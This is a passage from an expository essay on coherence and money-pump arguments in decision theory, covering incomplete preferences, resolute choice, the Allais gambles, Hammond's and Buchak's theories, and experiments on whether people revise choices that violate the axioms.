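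Gustafsson then argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped. When the diner is choosing between onion and mushroom at a penny, and can no longer have the mushroom free, the missed chance is a sunk cost. Gustafsson extends this to the pump with the payment first. At the first offer the diner hasn't missed anything yet, but she can predict that she won't end up with the free slice whatever she does, because she would accept one of the later offers. So Gustafsson concludes that she should treat its loss as already certain, and choose between onion and mushroom at a penny on their merits.

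Gustafsson does allow some facts about the past to matter. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she was indifferent before the toss. Gustafsson thinks this change is fine, because a treat that Abigail wins fairly is a different outcome from one that she gets by favouritism.

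Most people would probably agree with Gustafsson about both fairness and sunk costs. But the diner might not, and nothing in the structure of her preferences shows that she is wrong. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. This is a serious problem if the argument is meant to persuade, because coherence arguments seemed promising for reasoning with an agent whatever it valued. An agent that cares how it got its pizza would have to accept that it shouldn't care before the argument could persuade it, and a money pump can't show that without assuming it.

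With an AI system, we can at least try to find out which distinctions it makes. The waiter could offer to give the diner her penny back and skip the swaps. If she only wanted pizza, she should accept, but if she wanted the swaps themselves, she should refuse. The test isn't conclusive, because Shah's construction will supply a utility function that fits either answer. We can learn from it only if we assume that the agent cares about something fairly simple and keeps caring about it across tests. In his discussion with Grace, Shah says that the coherence argument works under roughly that assumption, and that anyone who makes the assumption has already assumed the agent is goal-directed.

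## Which axioms can an agent reject without loss?

The diner with cyclic preferences pays for a pizza she already had, even though she foresees every offer. Agents that violate one of the other axioms are harder to argue against, because each argument needs a further premise about how an agent should plan or what it may care about. The agent can often reject that premise and lose little or nothing.

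### An agent that cannot rank two things

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent gives the egg (A) 10 for money and 0 for sentiment, and the album (B) 0 for money and 10 for sentiment. The agent is sure only that money deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with sentiment getting the rest, and it prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher weighted score at every weight in that range. A-minus is the egg less a fee that lowers its money score to 9.

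| | Money weighted 0.6 | Money weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the egg | 6 | 4 |
| A-minus: the egg, less a fee | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| B: the album | 4 | 6 |

The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it ranks neither of them against B. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because it would then prefer B, the album, to A-minus, which is A with the fee. So its preferences are incomplete, though it can still pick arbitrarily when it has to choose.

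Incomplete preferences are common and hardly look irrational. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Duarte represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of a single one. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high on every function in the family.

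However, the agent can lose money through a series of trades. Someone offers it the album in exchange for the egg, and it may accept, since it doesn't prefer the egg. They then offer to swap the album for A-minus, which is the egg less a fee, and it may accept that too. It could have kept the egg without paying anything. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

But the agent could refuse either swap without acting against any of its preferences. Gustafsson, who defends completeness, concedes that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may end up just swapping an album for an egg.

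### A policy that blocks the pump

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it gives up the egg (A) for the album, it has turned down A, so it must then keep the album rather than take A-minus, which it likes less than A.

Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could go against its preferences only by ruling out Y, because X is better than Y, and leaving the agent with Z, which it likes less than Y. But by transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too, so an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have turned X down.

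The policy doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that such an agent could also look at the whole series of offers and plan around it. It could, but it would have to act against one of its preferences. To keep her mushroom pizza without paying, the diner would have to refuse the last offer, a slice of pineapple, even though she prefers pineapple.

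In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the policy into a general rule for choosing between plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent may pick any plan that isn't worse than another plan still open to it and wasn't worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds for agents that reason backwards. It also holds for agents that pick the best-looking plan at each step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons containing a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

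Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which does force a cautious agent to pay. The agent starts with the egg and knows that it will get four offers. The bargaining ends when the agent accepts an offer, and if it refuses all four, it keeps the egg.

| Offer | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| First | The egg, less one fee |
| Second | The egg, less two fees |
| Third | The album |
| Fourth | The album, less one fee |

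The agent can't rank the egg against the album less a fee, so it might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with the album less a fee and can't get it anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent would accept. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less two fees and the album, and again the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with the egg less two fees and can't get it anything it prefers to the egg less one fee, so it accepts and pays a fee for an egg it already had.

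An agent that follows Thornley's policy escapes this pump as well. It won't take the album less a fee after turning down the album, or the egg less two fees after turning down the egg less one. It can foresee this, so it refuses the first two offers and ends up with either the egg or the album, without paying a fee. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans whenever they don't prefer to deviate. But he can't see what would be irrational about deviating, since by the fourth offer the agent can no longer get the album without paying a fee.

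An agent that just wants to avoid losses needs only to follow the policy reliably and know that it does, whether or not rationality requires the policy. Gustafsson thinks his argument for caution is no less plausible when the agent is certain that it would choose safely later. This is hard to believe, because such an agent would be giving something up to protect itself against something it knows won't happen.

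### Would the agent gain by filling the gaps?

An agent with incomplete preferences might do better by completing them, even if nobody can exploit it. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* with an example in which they have to share a pizza.

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
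| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get a few random offers to replace it. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would be happier with pepperoni than with mushroom.

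Before the offers begin, they could agree that John will stop vetoing the move from mushroom to anchovy and David will stop vetoing the move from anchovy to pepperoni. This completes the pair's preferences, with anchovy now between pepperoni and mushroom. It might be a bad deal for one of them, such as David if many people offer pepperoni for anchovy and hardly anyone offers anchovy for mushroom. So they randomise, with John giving up his veto with one probability and David giving up his with another. They end up with anchovy more often as John's probability rises and less often as David's rises, so some pair of probabilities leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged. The only effect of the contract is then that they sometimes get pepperoni, which they both prefer, instead of mushroom.

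Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works for any agent that prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If an agent has no such trio, a utility function already represents its preferences. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable.

Thornley replied that the pair gain from the contract because they use a shortsighted veto rule, not because their preferences are incomplete. An agent that looks ahead will accept anchovy in order to swap it for pepperoni later, so it gets the benefit without a contract. Under his fuller version of the policy, an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series ends in something it prefers, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that can't look ahead won't find out that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to want a contract.

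Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their traders to be farsighted when they sign the contract and shortsighted afterwards. They suggest that the foresight could come from a designer or a training process. In that case the agent would end up with complete preferences without being persuaded. But a designer wouldn't always have a reason to complete the agent's preferences. Suppose a shortsighted agent is equally likely to face two situations. In one, taking the album would later lead to a better egg, and in the other, taking the egg would later lead to a better album. The agent misses the better item half the time, whether the designer makes it always take the egg, makes it always take the album, or lets it pick arbitrarily.

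Wentworth's better objection was that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Suppose an agent that swaps mushroom for anchovy has a 50 per cent chance of then being able to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it makes the first swap, it will end up with either pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, or anchovy, which it can't rank against mushroom. Since the first swap might leave it with something better than mushroom and can't leave it with anything worse, it seems that the agent ought to make it. A commenter who took this view thought keeping the mushroom was a dominated strategy.

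Thornley rejects the principle behind this, because an agent with gaps in its preferences that follows the principle will have cyclic preferences. To see why, suppose the agent with the egg and the album is offered gambles on a coin toss. It prefers one gamble to another if the first has a better outcome on one side of the coin and the agent doesn't rank the two outcomes on the other side.

1. It prefers the album to a gamble that gives it the album less a fee on heads and the egg plus a bonus on tails.
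2. It prefers that gamble to the egg.
3. It prefers the egg to a gamble that gives it the egg less a fee on heads and the album plus a bonus on tails.
4. It prefers that gamble to the album.

Someone who finds the principle compelling could treat this as a reason to fill the gaps, but an agent that is happy with its gaps can just as well treat it as a reason to reject the principle, and loses nothing it can identify.

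### Is the policy completeness under another name?

After turning down the egg, an agent that follows the policy will reliably choose the album over A-minus, as if it preferred the album. Wentworth similarly argued in a comment on Petersen's essay that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth thinks this means the agent completes its preferences straight away.

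Petersen answers that choosing an option doesn't show that the agent ranked the others lower. A mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way.

We can test for the difference by giving the agent fresh choices, in which it hasn't turned anything down. Its choices between the egg and the album will vary, as will its choices between the album and A-minus, but it will always choose the egg over A-minus. If we treat the varying choices as ties, no utility function fits this pattern, because the egg and A-minus would each have to tie with the album and therefore with each other. So following the policy isn't the same as having complete preferences.

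The difference can disappear if we see the agent make only one series of choices, since a plan it picked arbitrarily may look just like a utility maximiser's. Wentworth's description is then a fair account of what we would observe. Options that the agent didn't foresee can also narrow its later choices, but Petersen shows that this has a limit. Suppose we sort the options into groups so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. If comparability and preference are transitive, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, if all the eggs are in one group and all the albums in another, unexpected offers may rule out particular eggs and albums, but never all of either.

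Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap in its preferences may not mind if somebody fills it, because the new preference would lead it to choose things that are no worse by its current standards. An argument for completeness can't show that this agent loses anything by keeping the gap, but the agent may have no reason to resist the argument.

Rejecting completeness doesn't free an agent from all the other axioms. Gustafsson has two money pumps that work without completeness, one against cyclic preferences and the other against some violations of independence, including the Allais choices. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, but goes slightly too far in suspecting that money pumps establish none of these axioms without it.

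### The Allais gambles in two stages

Someone who makes each of the Allais choices just once loses nothing, so we have to spread a choice over time to produce a loss.

Suppose an agent holds Gamble 4, and we hold the draw in two stages. First we announce whether the winning ticket is one of tickets 12 to 100, which pay nothing. If it isn't, the agent has a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, and we offer to swap this for $500,000. An agent that plans to accept the swap effectively has Gamble 3. Suppose that, like Savage, the agent would prefer the $500,000 at that point. Before the draw, we also offer to cancel the swap for $1. What the agent does next depends on how it plans.

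- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will stick to it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it would actually carry out.
- A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if it would have chosen differently without the plan.

| Chooser | Before the draw | If the ticket is from 1 to 11 | Result |
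|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps its $1 and plans to refuse the swap | Accepts the swap | Gamble 3 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $1 to cancel the swap | Has no swap to consider | Gamble 4, $1 poorer |
| Resolute | Keeps its $1 and plans to refuse the swap | Refuses the swap | Gamble 4 |

The resolute chooser does best and the naive chooser worst by the preferences that all three have before the draw. The sophisticated chooser ends up $1 poorer than the resolute one on every ticket, so it has followed a dominated strategy. The naive chooser's average winnings fall from $250,000 to $55,000, though it is better off if ticket 1 wins. We could also make the naive chooser lose on every ticket. If it started with Gamble 3, it would pay $1 to change to Gamble 4, and then, if the ticket was from 1 to 11, pay another $1 to change back.

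The resolute chooser's success also has a drawback. At the second stage it refuses $500,000 that it would otherwise prefer to take, and if ticket 1 wins, it gets nothing. Whether it has done well by its own preferences depends on whether we judge it before or after the first announcement.

An agent that prefers the ten-in-eleven chance at the second stage has the same problem with Gambles 1 and 2. Gustafsson also describes a money pump that works whichever the agent prefers at that stage. A coin toss between Gambles 2 and 3 gives a 5 per cent chance of $2,500,000, a 50 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. A coin toss between Gambles 1 and 4 gives the same chances. Suppose the agent starts with the first coin toss. Once the coin has landed, it will pay a little, say $2, to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1 or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4. Either way, it will have paid $2 for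 the chances it started with. If it foresees this, it will pay $1 in advance to avoid the later offers, even though it could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that an agent that behaves sensibly in decision trees must satisfy independence. According to Levi, Hammond thought people could settle much of the dispute about rational choice by seeing what follows from valuing acts by their consequences. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) includes a plain-language summary of Hammond's argument; Claude wrote the summary and Hammond approved it. The argument has three main premises.

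- Consequentialism: if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: at any point in a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the agent's decision rule covers every finite decision tree.

In the Allais case, an agent could choose between Gambles 3 and 4 in one go or after the first announcement. The same consequences are achievable either way, so by consequentialism the agent must choose the same way in both. By consistency, its choice after the announcement must match the choice it would make if offered only $500,000 or a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. So it picks Gamble 3 only if it would take the $500,000. The same reasoning applies to Gambles 1 and 2, where the 89 tickets pay $500,000 instead of nothing. The choice after the announcement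 is identical, so an agent that picks Gamble 1 must also pick Gamble 3.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) derives the same axioms from a test based on regret. An agent passes if it can explain its behaviour in every finite decision tree as avoiding consequences that it could have predicted it would regret. Gilboa's test leaves an agent free to reject any axiom, but Hammond proves that an agent can pass his only if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent.

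Completeness comes almost entirely from the way Hammond sets up the problem. The decision rule must always allow at least one option, and if it allows both, they count as equally good. As Grilo acknowledges, the result therefore can't distinguish an agent that is indifferent from one that can't compare the options. The agent with the egg and the album still has to give up one of Hammond's premises, namely consistency. In a fresh choice it may take either the album or A-minus, but after turning down the egg it may take only the album. The resolute chooser gives up the same premise, but the agent with incomplete preferences never has to choose something it likes less.

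### Machina's and McClennen's replies

The economist Mark Machina thinks that consistency assumes what Hammond is trying to prove. If an agent violates independence, the value it puts on one possible outcome depends on what else could have happened. Only an agent that already accepts independence has a reason to ignore what could have happened but didn't, and treat the rest of a tree as a new problem. An agent that has just escaped an 89 per cent chance of getting nothing has still borne that risk, so it may go on preferring the ten-in-eleven chance for the same reason that it preferred Gamble 4 at the start. It refuses the swap because it doesn't want it, so it has no reason to pay $1 to cancel it.

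The philosopher Edward McClennen, who introduced resolute choice, assumes that having a plan is a reason to follow it, whereas Machina assumes that past risks can affect what an agent now prefers. McClennen allows that the agent might prefer the $500,000 if it considered the second stage by itself. But the agent adopted its plan because of where the whole plan led, and resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones, so he concludes that a rational agent can let the plan settle the later choice.

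Gustafsson argues against several versions of resolute choice. If the agent still prefers the $500,000 all things considered, sticking to the plan means choosing against its own preference. The plan saved the agent from something worse earlier, but by the second stage this no longer gives the agent a reason to refuse. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences being criticised. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to deviate, it has an option at the start that the original problem didn't include, and somebody could charge for that option.

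These objections are more damaging to McClennen than to Machina. Machina's agent doesn't have to change its preferences or act against them, because those preferences depended on the whole gamble from the beginning. Gustafsson could still reply that a risk the agent has survived is like a sunk cost and shouldn't matter. Hammond includes anything that ought to affect the decision in the description of the consequences. But if $500,000 after a narrow escape counts as a different consequence from $500,000 without one, the Allais choices no longer violate independence. To rule those choices out, Hammond would have to add that a rational agent can't care about the difference, which Machina denies.

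### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that gives precise values to gambles and allows the Allais choices. Put a gamble's outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. The function r increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and a 10 per cent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1 per cent.

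Let the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p².

| | Calculation | Risk-weighted | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² + 0.10² | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² + 0.10² | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The cautious agent chooses Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose Gambles 2 and 4. Their choices differ because they value one extra ticket differently. For the cautious agent, raising the chance of winning something from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to the weight, whereas raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021. For the expected-utility maximiser, each change adds 0.01.

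Buchak treats r as part of what the agent values. It represents how the agent trades off security against the chance of something better, separately from how much it wants each prize and how likely it thinks each one is. So we can't tell the agent that it has misjudged the prizes or the odds. Since r always increases with p, the agent also never picks a gamble that does worse than another in every state of the world.

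However, an agent that uses the formula can still lose money over a series of choices. After the first announcement, the ten-in-eleven chance is worth about 1.65 to this agent and the $500,000 only 1, so it prefers to take the risk. If it holds Gamble 1 and can swap at the second stage, it expects to end up with Gamble 2 and will pay a small fee to prevent this. To avoid paying, it needs Machina's view of past risks or McClennen's view of plans. Otherwise, someone who arranged the right series of offers could charge it the fee.

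### Fairness across possible outcomes

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, rejects independence for a different reason. He gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those are the only options they choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob is so likely to get what he wants most that they think Alice should get her choice otherwise. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence.

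If Bob doesn't get the job, a money pumper might expect the couple to pay a penny to move to Boston after all. They refuse, because they still count the outcome in which Bob would have got what he wanted. They are resolute, but they don't feel that they are acting against their preferences, because they care about fairness across all the outcomes that were possible when they made the plan.

Garrabrant thinks a single person could treat their different kinds of preferences the same way. The example is more convincing for a couple, because Alice can have a claim against Bob, while it's less clear that someone's love of travel can have a claim against their love of money.

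### Continuity

Continuity is the easiest of the four axioms to reject without loss. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. This person will pay a fixed amount to remove a risk of death even if the risk is almost zero. Gustafsson calls his argument against such preferences "almost a money-pump argument", because the person does get a slightly smaller risk for the money. The argument has to assume that paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability is irrational, and he admits that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what you could keep for free. Hammond also has to add continuity as a separate assumption. Continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, which compare options by the most important value first and use the others only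 to break ties. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* allows probabilities outside the ordinary number system and derives a lexicographic version of expected utility. The real drawback of lexicographic preferences is that the lesser values hardly ever matter. Someone who put survival strictly first would never cross a road to buy candy, though they might think that was the right decision.

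### What the receiver has to grant

| Axiom | Extra premise | Who rejects the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Options that the agent has turned down should not affect its later choices, even between things it can't rank | Thornley and Petersen |
| Transitivity, for cyclic preferences | The agent should take a swap it prefers, even if it planned to refuse | McClennen, and an agent that wanted the trades themselves |
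| Independence | The agent should treat the rest of a decision tree as a new problem | Machina, McClennen and Garrabrant |
| Continuity | It is irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability | Anyone who puts one value, such as survival, strictly before the others |

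## Do people change their choices when shown the arguments?

Most of the people who reject the premises of these arguments in print are philosophers and economists who have studied the arguments for years. Experimenters have shown simpler arguments to business people and students who had just violated an axiom, to see whether they would change their choices, as Savage changed his.

### The first experiments

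In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tested five postulates of decision theory on business people, using stylised financial decisions. For the Allais gambles, according to Mongin, each subject made both choices and then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One answer gave choices consistent with the independence axiom and a paraphrase of the axiom as the reason. The other gave the Allais choices, with the value of certainty as the reason. The subject wrote down which answer they preferred and why. After two more rounds of this, MacCrimmon interviewed the subjects face to face about the competing reasons.

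During the interviews, subjects moved towards the axiom. But MacCrimmon didn't report how many ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted. An interviewer who only means to explain an argument may sound as if he is recommending it.

In a 1974 study, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave subjects written arguments instead of interviewing them. The 29 subjects made hypothetical choices, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and chose again. Those who had obeyed Savage's independence axiom read an argument in the style of Allais, and those who had violated it read one in the style of Savage. At the end, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices, which violate the axiom. In a second experiment, different subjects rated the two arguments before choosing. Their ratings and choices conflicted, with one favoring Allais and the other favoring expected utility,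 and Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two experiments.

In 1974, Moskowitz let subjects discuss the problems freely with each other between two rounds of choices. Their choices moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion of subjects kept the Allais choices.

People moved towards the axiom when they discussed it, as in MacCrimmon's study, but mostly didn't when they only read about it, as in Slovic and Tversky's. Discussion may not explain the difference, because the studies also described the gambles differently. MacCrimmon described them by states of the world, as Savage's ticket table does, whereas Slovic and Tversky gave only the probabilities. Mongin thinks that leaving out the states may have favoured the Allais choices.

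### Choosing a rule before choosing a gamble

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each axiom appeared as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Subjects could either apply the rule or make the choice themselves. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Any of these decisions could determine what a subject was paid, so selecting a rule they disagreed with could cost them money.

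Two of the six axioms were transitivity and independence. The other four were:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from a set of three, you also choose it when one of the others is removed.
- Stochastic dominance: you choose a lottery if, for every amount of money, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both of them doesn't change which one you choose. The Allais choices violate this condition as well as independence.
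- Consistency: if you choose one lottery over another, you always do.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered six "control axioms", each the opposite of a real axiom, to check that people weren't just agreeing with every rule. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, gives C to someone who chose A over B and B over C.

Next, the subjects chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to produce violations. Whenever someone broke a rule they had selected, the screen showed the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The last three columns of the table give percentages of violations, not of people. These percentages don't always add up to 100 because some people changed their choices in other ways.

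| Axiom | Selected it (%) | Of those, violated it (%) | Changed choices to fit (%) | Dropped the axiom (%) | Left the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 38 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Stochastic dominance | 90 | 85 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 43 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | 83 | 75 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 24 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | 85 | 46 | 79 | 0 | 13 |

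People selected the control axioms only about a tenth of the time. When their choices violated one of the six real axioms, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 13 per cent. For the control axioms, the figures were 20 and 35 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim all violations are.

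People who selected an axiom as one they wanted to follow were no better at following it. They violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result for independence is weaker than the overall one, since people left almost half of the conflicts alone. Some may have done so because they were tired. Across all the axioms, people left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where refusing a rule cost $1, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

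Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence alone, with 500 people. Three-quarters selected the axiom and a quarter selected its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit it in 31 per cent of cases. People who had selected the opposite rule and then broke it changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate. So some of the revisions may show only that people like to stick to a rule they have picked, whatever it is.

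People who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent, compared with 27 per cent and 30 per cent for those with above-average scores. This is only a correlation, but it isn't what we would expect if careful thought led people to accept the axiom.

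### An argument against whatever you chose

In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people playing for real money. Each gamble was shown as a row of a hundred lottery tickets. In both pairs of gambles, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble the subjects chose. The subjects then read one argument against the choices they had made, and chose again.

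| First choices | Argument they read | Kept to their side | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 obeyed the sure-thing principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 violated it | Savage's | 28 | 32 |

Before seeing the arguments, 60 people violated Savage's principle, and afterwards 61 did. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, which is to take the riskier gamble in the first pair and the safer one in the second. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 showed the Allais pattern. Half of the 32 people who switched to following the principle had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody seems to have defended.

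After reading Allais's argument, 31 people switched from obeying the sure-thing principle to the Allais pattern, while 16 switched the other way after reading Savage's. The researchers concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive, but more people had read it. Only 36 per cent of its readers switched, compared with 53 per cent of those who read Savage's. The experiment shows that both arguments can change people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that Allais's is more persuasive.

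It is also hard to know how many of the switches the arguments caused, because no group chose again without reading anything. People often answer the same question differently the second time. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, almost half of those who selected the consistency rule later broke it.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The experiments' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In Osnabrück, about half of the people who had violated the principle came to obey it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in Ohio, people corrected about a third of their violations of independence. The main difference concerns people who had obeyed the axiom from the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to participants who had broken a rule they themselves had selected, so people who already obeyed independence had no chance to abandon it. In Osnabrück, people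 who had obeyed it read Allais's argument, and more than a third of them switched to violating it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's headline figures also combine axioms that people treat very differently. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data, accounting for many of the answers coming from the same people, to test whether people corrected their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its opposite. People clearly did so only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For consistency, so few people selected the opposite rule that the test could hardly have detected a difference. For independence, the large online sample showed no difference either.

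Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Those who had selected and violated the axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect was real but much smaller than in the original laboratory study. Just over half of the participants had selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully.

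Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who don't correct violations of independence may reject the axiom, or may not see that they have done anything wrong, because the axiom involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. The revision rates don't distinguish between these explanations. A low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that people reject an axiom, since 90 per cent of people selected stochastic dominance, yet they corrected only 29 per cent of their violations of it.

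The experiments also differ in whether people hear a reason to violate the axiom. The economist Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors objected that stating a plausible-looking rule is already an argument for following it, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people no argument against it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to meet this objection. They left out the control axioms, which might have made the real ones look better by comparison, called each rule a "choice assistant", and let everyone revise all their decisions. They also used gambles where avoiding regret was a reason to violate the axioms.

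In one of their problems, the first option gives a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The second gives the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so the first dominates it. But the two options pay €30 on different numbers. If one of the second option's winning numbers comes up, someone who took the first gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with the same structure, 42 per cent of 90 people took the dominated option.

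The main analysis covered 237 people in Bonn. They selected stochastic dominance 83 per cent of the time and transitivity 68 per cent, but branch independence only 40 per cent, about half the rate in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional, though for stochastic dominance there were roughly as many mistakes as intentional violations.

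That 70 per cent is probably too high. Someone might turn down the choice assistant because they like to make their own decisions, violate the axiom without noticing, and then click through the revision screens without changing anything. Herweg and colleagues would count this as an intentional violation, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck would not have offered this person a revision. Many people do nothing, and the two designs rest on opposite assumptions about them.

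The rules also differed in how abstract they were. People in Ohio approved of a rule about coloured circles without seeing what it would require of them, while people in Osnabrück saw how the principle applied to particular tickets. Someone could agree with the Ohio rule and then dislike what it implies for the Allais gambles. But abstraction alone doesn't explain the enthusiasm in Ohio, because the rules in Bonn were just as abstract and people liked some of them much less. Both the Ohio and the Osnabrück researchers have called for an experiment that directly compares the two ways of explaining an axiom.

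Recent evidence on independence is mixed. According to Herweg and colleagues, Benjamin and his co-authors asked people to choose between gambles described in one stage, and then between the same gambles described in two. When people saw both sets of answers together, they revised them, on average, in the direction that independence requires, although nobody had mentioned the axiom to them. But Bayle and colleagues cite a second large study from Osnabrück, published in 2025, in which violations again persisted after people had read the arguments.

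### Were people just being polite?

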